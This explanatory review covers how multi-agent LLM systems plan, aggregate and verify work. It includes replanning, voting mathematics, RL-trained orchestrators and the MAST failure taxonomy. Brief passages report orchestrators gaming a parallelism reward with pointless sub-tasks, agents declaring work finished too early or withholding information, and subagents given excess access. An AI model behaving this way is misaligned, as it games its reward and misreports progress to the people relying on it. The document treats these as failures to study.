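A planner writes the sub-questions and arranges them in a directed acyclic graph, which shows which sub-questions depend on which others and has no circular dependencies. Each sub-question comes with a type of worker, a priority and criteria for a complete answer. Up to three workers run at a time, and work on a sub-question starts only after the ones it depends on have finished.

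A verifier then compares each result with its sub-question. It gives the result a completeness score from 0 to 1, lists missing points and contradictions, and recommends accepting the result, retrying or escalating the problem. A replanner can repeat weak sub-questions, add new ones and merge old results with new ones. The system stops and writes its answer when any one of five conditions holds:

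- At least 80% of the sub-questions have complete answers.
- Confidence reaches 75% and at least half of the sub-questions have complete answers.
- The last round improved the results by less than 5%.
- The system has used one million tokens.
- It has completed three rounds.

One example query is about why service quality declined and how this affected profit. After the first round, two of five sub-questions had complete answers. The replanner retried the other three and added two new ones, on external factors and on correlations in the data. Six of the seven then had complete answers, so the system moved on to the final report. The unfinished one, about customer feedback, still had a score of 0.45.

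Zhang and colleagues compared their system with a single agent and with a fixed sequence of workers that had no verifier. They used 25 queries and rated the answers from 1 to 5.

| System | Completeness | Source quality | Average tokens | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 3.1 | 2.6 | 100,000 | 165 seconds |
| Fixed sequence | 3.5 | 3.2 | 350,000 | 420 seconds |
| Full system | 4.2 | 4.1 | 850,000 | 900 seconds |

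The full system both planned each query separately and checked the results, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of checking. Claude Opus 4.5 was both the verifier inside the system and the first judge of the final answers. A system that revises its work until one model finds it complete may score well when the same model grades it. Human experts reviewed the scores and changed fewer than 15% of them, usually by half a point.

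More than three-quarters of the queries ended because of diminishing returns, the token budget or the limit on rounds, so the system wrote most of its reports without reaching either of its two targets for completeness and confidence.

Most replanning retried existing sub-questions rather than adding new ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that failed tools and poor searches caused more gaps than bad plans did. However, the replanner's instructions required it to retry every incomplete sub-question and called for new ones mainly when overall completeness was between 0.5 and 0.8. The verifier also scored answers to questions already in the plan, so it had less chance to find a missing question.

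The debt example would probably pass. All three sub-questions have complete, well-sourced answers, so the system would be above the 80% threshold and would write a report that omits the credit line. Zhang and colleagues describe a related weakness, in which the verifier may accept a well-sourced but irrelevant answer because the planner framed the sub-question badly.

### Tracing an error to its source

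Once a checker finds an error, the system has to decide what to run again. Xu and Tai, whose system builds new agents for each task, sort errors into three groups, each with its own remedy. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the debt question, with an extra worker that calculates the shortfall.

| Error | What went wrong | Remedy | Debt example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | A worker had correct inputs but produced a wrong output | Retry that worker with feedback | The filings worker misses "in thousands" and reports $480,000 |
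| Upstream | A worker received a wrong input from another worker | Rerun the source of the error, then the affected worker | The shortfall worker subtracts correctly but receives $480,000 |
| Structural | The division of the task is flawed | Rebuild that part of the plan | No worker looks for a credit line |

Xu and Tai give the example of a program that must return "true" if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The code uses "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". If the agent that analysed the specification didn't point out the strict inequality, the error is upstream, and that agent runs again. If it did and the coding agent ignored it, the error is local, and only the coding agent tries again. This distinction reduces the work of repair, since a local error doesn't require a new plan.

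A repair could fail if the verifier misdiagnoses the error. For example, if it treats the shortfall worker's result as a local error, that worker will repeat the same correct subtraction with the same wrong number.

Xu and Tai's system also checks each agent before it starts work. It confirms that the agent's code is valid and uses a language model to simulate the agent on sample inputs. On DROP, a test of reading comprehension that often requires arithmetic, the full system scored 82.7, compared with 75.6 without these early checks and 79.2 without planning. The scores come from single runs. The experiment also removed only parts of the stage that builds the agents, so the benefit of sorting errors once the agents are at work remains unclear.

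This scheme would classify the missing credit line as a structural error. But it classifies errors only when a worker's output fails a check, and in the debt example every output passes.

### Who holds the plan in production systems

Anthropic's 2025 product Claude Research uses the same basic loop to answer questions using many sources. According to *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, from the newsletter theaiengineer, a lead agent plans the research and starts three to five subagents in parallel. The lead agent then reads their summaries and can start more subagents if something is missing. A separate pass adds the citations.

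Much of this loop depended on written instructions. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out that Anthropic's prompts set the roles of particular subagents and how many the lead agent should start. Such rules guard against the lead agent's tendency to start 50 subagents for a simple task.

Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* reports that multi-agent systems outperformed single agents by 90.2% in internal research on tasks with several independent lines of enquiry. Epoch AI's newsletter reports that the multi-agent version of Claude Research used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent, and that token use alone explains 80% of the variation in performance. A large part of the gain may therefore come from reading more, regardless of how good the lead agent's plan is.

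In 2026, Anthropic introduced a different arrangement, called dynamic workflows, in its coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) lists three problems that arise when one agent plans and carries out a long task in the same context window. The agent may declare the job done too early, for instance after 35 of 50 items in a security review. It tends to favour its own findings when judging them. It can also drift from the original goal, especially after the system has repeatedly summarised the conversation to save space.

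Anthropic's documentation describes the solution as a change in "who holds the plan". In the older arrangement, Claude decides turn by turn which subagent to start, and every result enters a context window. In a dynamic workflow, Claude writes the plan as a short program. The program then starts the subagents, repeats steps, stores the intermediate results and passes only the final answer back to Claude. Users can read the program before they approve a run.

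Ordinary code that starts one agent for each of 50 items will start all 50, but it won't correct a bad plan. If Claude writes a program with three workers for the debt question, the program will run those three and finish, and the credit line will still be missing.

A program can also lose a sub-task that it did assign. When a worker in a parallel group fails permanently, the run continues with an empty value instead of its result, and the sample program in the documentation removes empty values before the next step. Unless the program also reports the failure, the final agent may get no sign that the sub-task existed. Anthropic's built-in research workflow reports one such failure by listing claims as unverified when its verifiers cannot check them.

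Users can ask Claude to change the program and run it again. The system reuses the saved results of finished agents up to the first one whose instructions have changed, then runs that agent and everything after it again. An analyst who notices the missing credit line could have Claude add a fourth worker after the original three. The system would then reuse the three reports, run the new worker and write a new answer.

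The largest example in Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* is the translation of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Hundreds of agents translated the files in parallel, with two reviewers for each file. Another loop then fixed errors until the program built and its tests ran cleanly. The work produced about 750,000 lines of code in eleven days, and 99.8% of the existing tests passed.

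The Bun project suited this method unusually well. The old program provided a complete list of files, so it was easy to tell whether every file had a worker. The tests also provided an external check. A question such as whether a company can repay its debt has no ready list of necessary sub-tasks and no test of the answer.

### Meta-agents trained by reinforcement learning

The systems described so far rely mainly on prompts to tell a model how to coordinate. Developers can instead train the meta-agent with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and receives a numerical reward for good results. Epoch AI predicted in August 2025 that this kind of training would replace prompts that assign fixed roles.

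Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, trained an orchestrator that they call a puppeteer. It doesn't write a plan. At each step, it looks at the state of the task and picks one agent to act next:

aₜ ~ π(Sₜ, τ)

Here τ is the task, Sₜ is everything the agents have produced by step t, and π is the orchestrator, which gives each agent a probability of being chosen. The chosen agent, aₜ, adds its output to the state, and the orchestrator picks again. Some agents search or write code, while others criticise, revise or summarise. The process ends when the orchestrator chooses the agent whose job is to terminate it. In this design, the orchestrator learns whether to include a checking step.

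The reward combines the quality of the final answer with the cost of reaching it:

R_T = r − λC_T at the last step

Rₜ = γRₜ₊₁ − λCₜ at every earlier step

For questions with a known answer, r is 1 if the system is right and 0 if it is wrong. Cₜ is a penalty for the computation a step uses, and its formula makes the penalty larger for later steps. The researchers set λ, the weight of this penalty, to 0.1, and γ, which slightly discounts later rewards, to 0.99. The orchestrator therefore learns to drop agents that rarely improve the answer, which could include a critic that only occasionally finds an error, even if that error is serious.

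With a mixed group of larger models, the average score on four benchmarks rose from 0.689 at the start of training to 0.773 afterwards. With smaller models, it rose only from 0.627 to 0.632. The smaller models' scores fell on two of the four benchmarks, including software development, where they dropped from 0.665 to 0.627.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI uses a trained orchestrator in its Kimi models. Schmid explains in *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* that the orchestrator in Kimi K2.5 has one tool for creating subagents and another for assigning tasks to them. Training changes the orchestrator but not the subagents. If both changed at once, it would be harder to tell which had caused a better or worse result.

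Kimi's *Agent Swarm* describes two ways for such training to go wrong. The orchestrator may hand everything to one subagent, or it may create pointless sub-tasks that only give the appearance of parallel work. For the debt question, it could assign ten workers to read one page each of the same short document. The reward therefore depends on the quality of the final result, the amount of real parallel work and the share of sub-tasks that the subagents complete. Kimi also measures how long the slowest subagent takes at each stage, so splitting a task is rewarded only if it saves time.

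In the debt example, the share of completed sub-tasks would be 100%, because the credit line never became a sub-task. Only the first part of the reward, answer quality, could train the orchestrator to include it. By the time of Kimi K2.6, the main agent could direct up to 300 subagents over up to 4,000 steps, according to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*.

A reward for the final answer also doesn't show which part of the coordination failed. *SwarmBench* (2026) uses a language model as a judge to score orchestrators separately on decomposition, delegation and aggregation. Mathematics problems had the lowest scores for decomposition. Aggregation was the weak point on tasks that require combining many partial results into one answer.

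Trained orchestrators can also depend too heavily on the workers they trained with. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) discusses Conductor, a small orchestrator that learns to split tasks, choose workers and decide which results each worker may see. Such orchestrators can get better results from a group of strong models than any of them achieves alone. But those that learn during training which worker to choose have trouble with new workers. The orchestrator in *E³-Orch* (2026) instead reads a profile of each worker's abilities, costs and tools. It sets an intermediate goal, plans and delegates the sub-tasks for that goal, and decides whether to start another round.

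In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) remove the meta-agent. Their agents learn to bid for the right to act, as in a market, while also learning to do the work. In their experiments, this worked better than other ways of coordinating the same trained agents, and larger groups lost less performance when some agents dropped out.

Most research on learned delegation concerns when to delegate and to whom. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) points out that this research largely leaves open which resources each subagent may use. The filings worker, for example, needs to read the company's public reports but not the analyst's email or the bank's client records. A meta-agent could choose the right worker for a sub-task and still give it far more access than the job requires.

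## Aggregation: turning several outputs into one answer

How the meta-agent can turn the workers' outputs into one answer depends on whether the workers answered different questions or the same one.

In the debt example, each worker answers a different question. The meta-agent combines the three answers, and a mistake in any of them can make the combined answer wrong. If each worker is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 73% of the time.

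The meta-agent could also ask all three workers the same question, such as how much debt is due next year. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two are right about 97% of the time. Repeating a question can reduce errors, but it takes three workers to find one figure, and it doesn't help if a sub-task, such as searching for a credit line, was never assigned.

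### Selecting, voting, merging and rewriting

There are four basic ways to combine answers to the same question. Merging and rewriting also work for answers to different questions.

| Operation | What happens | What it can recover | What it cannot recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting | A judge picks one output and leaves it unchanged | A right answer that only one worker gave | An answer that no worker gave |
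| Voting | The most common answer wins | A right answer that has more votes than any other | A right answer that too few workers gave |
| Merging | The meta-agent puts parts of several outputs together | Facts that some workers missed | The truth, where workers contradict each other |
| Rewriting | A model, called the aggregator, reads all the outputs and writes a new one | An answer that no worker gave | Evidence that the workers left out, unless the aggregator knows it or looks it up |

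Suppose five workers look up the debt. Three overlook the words "in thousands" and report $480,000, and two report $480 million. Voting gives the wrong figure. Selecting gives the right one if the judge sees that $480,000 is implausible, and merging gives the analyst both figures. An aggregator might find the right figure even if all five workers had reported $480,000, but it might also give a wrong answer when all five reports are correct.

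Merging suits outputs that are lists of separate findings. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. A group of 45 agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which ones were valid and new. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws. Agents that worked separately on assigned parts of the code found 21, using about a quarter as many tokens. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so a merged list would contain 275.

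Selecting and voting have an upper limit, because both can only return an answer that some worker gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, writes it as:

accuracy ≤ 1 − β

Here β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. On 330 competition maths problems, all 67 models in the study failed on the same 17, so β was 5.2% and no method of choosing among their answers could score above 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%, so a perfect selector would gain about 11 points over it. A real selector would gain less because it would sometimes fail to recognise the right answer.

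The limit is lower for open questions. When Chen gave models 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right. Without the answer options, there were 10 that no model got right. Some model in a large group can guess correctly when it has options to choose from, but a worker looking up a debt figure has none.

### How much a vote gains

Suppose five workers answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that exactly k of them are right is:

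C(5, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁵⁻ᵏ

C(5, k) is the number of ways to pick k workers out of five. The majority is right when three, four or five workers are right:

- Three right: 10 × 0.343 × 0.09 = 0.309
- Four right: 5 × 0.240 × 0.3 = 0.360
- Five right: 1 × 0.168 = 0.168

The sum is 0.837, so the vote is right about 84% of the time, 14 points more than a single worker.

Now suppose that half the time all five share one draw, meaning that they are all right or all wrong together. This could happen if they run on the same model and read the same confusing table. In that half of the cases, the vote is only as good as one worker:

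0.5 × 0.837 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.768

The vote is now right about 77% of the time, having lost half of its advantage. Adding workers recovers little of that advantage. Thirteen independent workers would be right 94% of the time, but with the shared draws they reach only 82%, and accuracy could not exceed 85% with any number of workers.

Real agents can make very similar choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents running on the same model gave a new code branch the same name.

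Voting also lowers accuracy when workers are wrong more often than right. If each of five independent workers answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Voting can still work on open questions if the wrong answers all differ, since two matching right answers can then win. In the debt example they don't differ, because every worker that overlooks "in thousands" reports the same wrong number.

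### The Six Sigma Agent and its independence assumption

Six Sigma is a manufacturing standard that allows at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) proposes meeting this standard with language models by voting on every small step.

One system splits a task into simple actions, such as extracting the line items from an invoice, and gives each action to five agents. It groups answers with the same meaning, so "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same vote. A language model then selects, from the largest group, the answer it rates most correct and complete. If too few agents agree, the system adds more, up to 13.

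Patel and colleagues give a rate of 3.4 defects per million for the full system, compared with 50,000 for a single agent that is wrong 5% of the time. According to their appendix, these rates come from the binomial formula used in the five-worker example. They are calculations that assume independent errors, not counts of mistakes in the invoices, support tickets and contracts that the paper describes. For 13 agents, the formula gives about one defect per million, and 3.4 is the target rate.

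The paper also has a formula for errors that are not independent:

error rate = (1 − ρ) × P + ρ × p

P is the error rate of an independent vote, p is the error rate of one agent, and ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors, which ranges from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (the agents always fail together). The shared-draws calculation above has the same form, with ρ = 0.5.

Patel and colleagues put the correlation (ρ) between different model families at about 0.08. With p at 0.05 and 13 agents, their formula then gives about 4,000 defects per million, which is about a twelfth of the rate for one agent but more than a thousand times the target. Almost all the remaining errors come from the term ρ × p, which stays the same however many agents vote. Going from five agents to 13 therefore only lowers the rate from about 5,100 to about 4,000.

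The paper nevertheless concludes that the system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99, but that number comes from an algebra mistake. With the equation solved correctly, the maximum tolerable correlation for 13 agents is about 0.00005.

Even if errors are independent, the default stopping rule creates a further problem. The system accepts an answer once 60% of the agents agree on it, so three matching wrong answers out of five would end the vote before more agents join. If wrong answers always match, as the binomial calculation assumes, this alone would cause about 1,200 defects per million.

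Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct an error that all the agents share. Their method may still be useful for actions with short, comparable answers, but a user would have to measure its error rate on real cases.

### Mixture-of-Agents

Voting requires a program to check whether answers match, which rules out most reports and explanations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, used rewriting instead. Several models, called proposers, answer the same request, and an aggregator reads all the answers and writes a better one. The aggregator is warned that some answers may be biased or wrong, and is told not to simply repeat them.

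The process can run through several layers:

yᵢ = ⊕ⱼ [Aᵢ,ⱼ(xᵢ)] + x₁

xᵢ₊₁ = yᵢ

Aᵢ,ⱼ is model j in layer i, and xᵢ is the text it receives. The symbol ⊕ means placing all the responses in the aggregator's instructions, and x₁ is the user's original request. Every model after the first layer reads the request and all the responses from the layer before. A single model in the last layer writes the final answer.

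Mixture-of-Agents, using six open-source models and three layers, scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. The benchmark has 805 requests, and for each one a GPT-4 model judges whether the system's answer is better than a reference answer. The score therefore measures one model's preferences and does not directly test whether the answers are correct.

Wang and colleagues also let the aggregator select one of the six answers unchanged, and this worked much worse than rewriting. In a two-layer version, six different proposers scored 61.3% and six samples from one model scored 56.7%, suggesting that variety among the models helped.

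Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, found the opposite when they repeated a better model. They took six samples from WizardLM, the strongest of the six proposers, and kept the same aggregator. This version, called Self-MoA, scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for the two-layer mix of six models. The original experiments had already hinted at this result, since WizardLM as the proposer scored 63.8%.

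Mixing models gives the aggregator more varied answers, but it also replaces some of the best model's answers with worse ones. Across about 70 mixes on each of three benchmarks, Li, Lin and colleagues found that both quality and variety improved the result, but quality mattered more. An increase of one standard deviation in the proposers' average accuracy was associated with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points, compared with 1.4 to 2.8 points for the same increase in variety.

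Combining different models can help when they are about equally good. After 30 samples from one model, adding a second model of similar quality raised accuracy by around 2 points, while adding one that was about 5% weaker lowered it by more than 1.5 points. Chen found a similar pattern with newer models. On hard questions, a plain majority vote among three models of unequal quality scored on average 10 points below the best of the three. When the models were of similar quality, combining them beat sampling the best one repeatedly by about 2.7 points.

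### Whether the aggregator can use a good answer

*When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) tested three ways of combining the same answers. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 42 tasks, most of them open-ended, and judges compared the combined answer with one from Claude Opus alone. A win rate of 50% means no difference.

| Operation | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
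|---|---|---|
| Selecting by a panel of three models | 81% | 61% |
| Voting by the three workers | 50% | 51% |
| Rewriting by Claude Sonnet | 18% | 31% |

The independent judges give a fairer comparison because the original judges had also made the selections. Selecting still came first and rewriting last, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues had found. This may be because Claude Sonnet was weaker than the models whose answers it rewrote.

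Maryanskyy and colleagues describe the value of a selector with a simple model:

Q = s × O + (1 − s) × M

A selector's skill can be measured by where the quality of the answers it picks falls between the team's average and the best answer to each task. Skill is 0 if the selector picks at random and 1 if it always picks the best answer. Suppose the team's answers average 60, the best answers average 90, and the strongest model alone scores 75. The selector then needs a skill above 0.5 for the team to do better than its strongest member, because 75 is halfway between 60 and 90.

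Many selectors fall short of this. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined up to 23 models on difficult science questions, using votes and a language model as judge. Larger groups nearly always did worse, and most groups scored below their best member, although a perfect selector would have gained a lot from them. Groups from a single model family did best. Repeated answers from one model also helped. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions, the best score from a single answer was 29.4%, and the best from a vote among five answers by one model was 32.2%.

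Poor answers can make an aggregator less accurate than it would be alone. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, Kim (2026) gave one aggregator 200 questions. It answered 46.5% correctly by itself, 41.5% after reading the answers of three weaker models, and 62.0% after reading those of three stronger ones.

An aggregator also loses any evidence that the workers leave out. In another of Kim's experiments, the aggregator scored 47.2% when it saw only the workers' answers and 65.6% when it saw the source documents instead. On a second benchmark, it scored 74.7% with only the answers, 91.0% with only the documents, and 80.7% with both. The workers' answers had led it away from conclusions it could reach from the documents. Short reports save space, but a source page showing that a figure is "in thousands" may be more useful than several workers' opinions about the figure.

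### ODSA: an orchestrator that never solves the problem

The meta-agents in earlier examples write the final answer themselves. *ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, November 2026) describes an orchestrator that only directs the work and accepts a worker's solution. It doesn't split up the problem, so every worker tries to solve all of it.

The orchestrator keeps one continuous conversation and has three actions:

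1. **Discover:** a new worker solves the problem using an approach that the orchestrator names.
2. **Compare:** a worker, called a comparer, reads several earlier solutions, checks where they disagree and writes its own.
3. **Accept:** the orchestrator proposes one solution as final, and a verifier tries to refute it.

Each worker starts with an empty context window. For short-answer problems, a summariser reduces the worker's reasoning to a numbered list of steps, so that the orchestrator and the comparers can see how it reached the answer. The orchestrator selects from the workers' solutions, but a comparer can decide that they are all wrong and give a new answer.

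The verifier receives only the problem and the proposed answer, not the steps behind it. This keeps a persuasive but faulty argument from influencing the verifier, but also prevents it from identifying the faulty step. If the verifier disagrees, the system adds the verifier's own answer to the other solutions and continues working. The orchestrator can propose an answer up to five times, and the system returns the fifth without verification.

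Meng and Zhang tested ODSA on 50 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, three times with each of three models. Within each run, the same model played every role. The table compares ODSA with simpler methods, all of which use about as much compute as ODSA except the single call.

| Method | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 42.7% | 45.3% | 62.0% |
| Voting | 44.7% | 49.3% | 65.3% |
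| Selecting | 37.3% | 53.3% | 74.7% |
| Rewriting once | 60.7% | 52.7% | 69.3% |
| ODSA | 60.7% | 50.0% | 75.3% |

ODSA improved on a single call with all three models, but it cost 11 to 22 times as much. No simpler method was best for all three. Selecting did badly with Gemma partly because Gemma replied in prose and the software took the first number in the reply as its choice. With only 50 problems, a difference of two or three points is about one problem per run.

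Meng and Zhang also measured conversion, the probability that the final answer is right when at least one of the solutions is right. ODSA's conversion was 81% to 82%, so it returned a wrong answer in nearly a fifth of the cases where a worker had found the right one. With GPT-OSS, the larger problem was that workers often didn't find the right answer. The accuracy of 50% and conversion of 81% imply that only about 62% of problems had a right solution to choose from.

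Comparers produced most of the final answers with two of the models and about half with the third. The verifier's own answers made up at most 12%. Removing the verifier lowered accuracy by 4.0 points with GPT-OSS and 3.3 with DeepSeek, but raised it by 3.3 with Gemma. Removing the comparers lowered it by at most 2 points. Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so the experiment doesn't show which part of ODSA produces the gain.

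### Facts that only one agent knows

Repeated answers are of little use if the decisive facts are split among the workers. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Suppose four agents must choose between offices A and B. All four know three advantages of A and one of B. Each agent also knows another advantage of B that the others don't.

Each agent's facts include three advantages of A and two of B, so the agent prefers A. The four agents' combined facts include five advantages of B, which makes B the better choice if all advantages count equally.

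Stasser and Titus introduced the hidden-profile experiment in 1985 to study human groups. As *Consilience* (2026) recounts, such groups tend to discuss the facts that several members know and neglect those that only one knows. A 2012 meta-analysis found that they are also much less likely to reach the right decision than groups in which everyone has all the facts.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a version in which groups of four AI agents discussed two options in areas such as hiring, investment and buying property, then voted for one. Each model took part in 400 trials. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from random choice.

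In Anthropic's experiment, a single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time. The models could weigh the facts once they had them, so the groups' errors must have come from the discussion or the vote. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses the same comparison to separate poor reasoning from poor communication.

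These groups had no meta-agent. A meta-agent that receives every fact is in the same position as the single agent, and no worker has to persuade the other three. But if the four workers send only their recommendations, the meta-agent receives four votes for office A, and neither voting nor selecting can produce B. If they send all the facts they know, it can count five advantages for B. Workers that don't talk to each other can't tell which of their facts are unique, so the meta-agent has to ask for all the relevant ones.

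A meta-agent may also give too much weight to repetition. Kim found that varying how often an answer appeared in the aggregator's input changed the aggregator's accuracy by about 8 points on questions where the workers disagreed. If all four reports repeat the same three facts in favour of office A, the meta-agent could treat them as twelve separate facts.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied group discussions among smaller open models. Agents in a correct minority failed to change the group's answer in 13.5% of discussions and succeeded in 5.8%. A hierarchy with one agent in charge made groups less likely to switch back and forth between answers, but it didn't reduce failures overall. Access to evidence made a much larger difference. A search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require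 facts from several documents.

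## Verification: how much an approval tells us

The value of a meta-agent's approval depends on what it checks for in a worker's report and how often it lets wrong outputs through.

### Well formed, complete and true

A checker may test whether an output follows the required format, covers everything in the sub-task, and matches the facts.

In the debt example, the filings worker might report "$480,000, due next year, from the debt table in the annual report". This answer is well formed, because it gives an amount in dollars, a date and a source, and it is complete, because the sub-task asked only for the debt due next year. But the amount is wrong, because the table gives amounts in thousands. A checker that looks only at format and completeness will approve it.

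Ordinary code can check the format, and format errors are common with weaker models. In tests of AgentVerse with the small model Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, *MASLab* (2025) attributes 53% of failures on MMLU-Pro, a test of college-level knowledge, to format errors. On the maths benchmark MATH, the figure was 57%. In some runs, the system never reached an answer because the recruiter didn't list the new agents in the required format. Users notice when an answer is missing, but they can't tell from correct formatting whether a figure is true.

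Finding an error also doesn't help if the system then ignores it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which classifies the failures of agents with separate contexts, calls this "detection without consequence". For example, a meta-agent might write that $480,000 looks low for this company and then use the figure anyway.

### The probability that an approved output is correct

Three quantities determine how much an approval is worth:

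- p is the worker's accuracy, or the share of its outputs that are correct.
- s is the share of correct outputs that the checker approves.
- f is the false acceptance rate, or the share of wrong outputs that the checker approves.

Suppose a worker produces 1,000 outputs, with p = 0.7, s = 0.95 and f = 0.3. Of the 700 correct outputs, the checker approves 665. Of the 300 wrong ones, it approves 90. It therefore approves 755 outputs, of which 665, or 88%, are correct. In general:

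P(correct | approved) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Now suppose the same checker reviews harder work, where p is only 0.3. It approves 285 of the 300 correct outputs and 210 of the 700 wrong ones, so only 58% of the approved outputs are correct. The checker's error rates are the same as before, but many more of the outputs it reviews are wrong.

The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds:

odds after approval = p / (1 − p) × s / f

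An approval here multiplies the odds that the output is correct by s / f, which is about 3.2, whatever the worker's accuracy. A checker that approves everything has s = f = 1, so its approval leaves the odds unchanged.

Reducing false acceptances usually helps more than approving a few more correct outputs. If 70% of outputs are correct (p = 0.7), lowering the false acceptance rate f from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the chance that an approved output is correct from 88% to 96%. Raising s, the share of correct outputs that are approved, from 0.95 to 1 with f still at 0.3 raises that chance only to 89%.

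A developer can estimate p, s and f by having people mark a sample of outputs, but a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 30 of 100 outputs are wrong and the checker approves 9 of them, the estimate of f is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 46%. Even if p and s are known exactly, that interval means the share of approved outputs that are correct could be from 83% to 94%.

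### Retrying until the checker approves

Many systems ask a worker to try again after a rejection. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance that such a system delivers a correct answer within N attempts. If A = ps + (1 − p)f is the chance that the checker approves any one attempt, then:

P(correct answer delivered) = (ps / A) × (1 − (1 − A)ᴺ)

The first factor is the probability that an approved output is correct, and the second is the probability that the checker approves at least one attempt. Only the second depends on N. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that p, s and f stay the same.

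The table applies it to the harder work, with p = 0.3.

| Attempts allowed | Correct answer approved | Wrong answer approved | Nothing approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 21.0% | 50.5% |
| 3 | 50.2% | 37.0% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 57.5% | 42.4% | 0.1% |

More attempts produce more answers, but the share of approved answers that are correct stays at 58% in every row. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already shown that this fixed share limits accuracy however much computing power a system uses. They also found that the best number of attempts is often below ten when wrong answers carry a penalty.

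If some sub-tasks are harder than others, retrying can make approvals less reliable. Suppose half of the sub-tasks have p = 0.7 and half have p = 0.3. With one attempt each, 76% of approved outputs are correct. If the system retries every sub-task until the checker approves, this falls to 73%, because a larger share of the approved outputs comes from hard sub-tasks.

In practice, problems vary greatly in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. According to Iyengar, the real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

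The filings worker could be in the same position. If it misses the words "in thousands" every time, p is 0 for this sub-task and every approval is a mistake. With f = 0.3 and independent verdicts, the chance of at least one false approval in ten attempts is 97%.

Feedback can change this, because it makes the next attempt depend on the last. If the meta-agent tells the worker to check the table's units, p may rise sharply, whereas just asking for another attempt gives the worker no new information.

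Small error rates also add up when a task has many parts. If ten parts each have an 88% chance of being correct and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is only about 28%. To raise that chance to 90% with the same p and s, the checker would have to approve about 2.3% of wrong outputs instead of 30%.

### How verification fails in multi-agent systems

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) examines how often checking is done badly in real runs. Its dataset contains 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, including MetaGPT, Magentic-One and ChatDev, another simulated software company.

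Human experts first read about 150 traces and described the failures without a fixed list. They grouped these failures into types and refined the definitions until separate annotators largely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model then applied the definitions to the larger set of traces. Its agreement with the experts was lower, at 0.77.

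The resulting taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three categories. The percentages are shares of all failures found, not of runs, since one run can contain several failures.

| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps (15.7%); not recognising when to stop (12.4%); disobeying the task specification (11.8%); losing conversation history (2.8%); disobeying the role specification (1.5%) |
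| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Actions that don't match the reasoning (13.2%); drifting from the task (7.4%); not asking for clarification (6.8%); restarting the conversation (2.2%); ignoring another agent's input (1.9%); withholding information (0.8%) |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Incorrect verification (9.1%); missing or incomplete verification (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

Missing and incorrect verification together make up 17.3% of the failures. Better checking might prevent a larger share of bad answers, since a checker could also catch the effects of other failures. For example, a worker disobeying its instructions counts as a design failure in the taxonomy, but a good checker could still reject the result.

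In one example of weak verification, agents reviewing a chess program written by ChatDev made superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but did not test whether the program followed the rules of chess.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two of the frameworks. In ChatDev, they first clarified the agents' roles. In a second version, they let the work go back for revision until a senior agent confirmed that it had satisfied every review. The original ChatDev solved 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%). The version with clearer roles solved 11 (34.4%), and the version with the revision loop solved 13 (40.6%) but still failed on 19. With so few tasks, the improvement could be partly due to chance.

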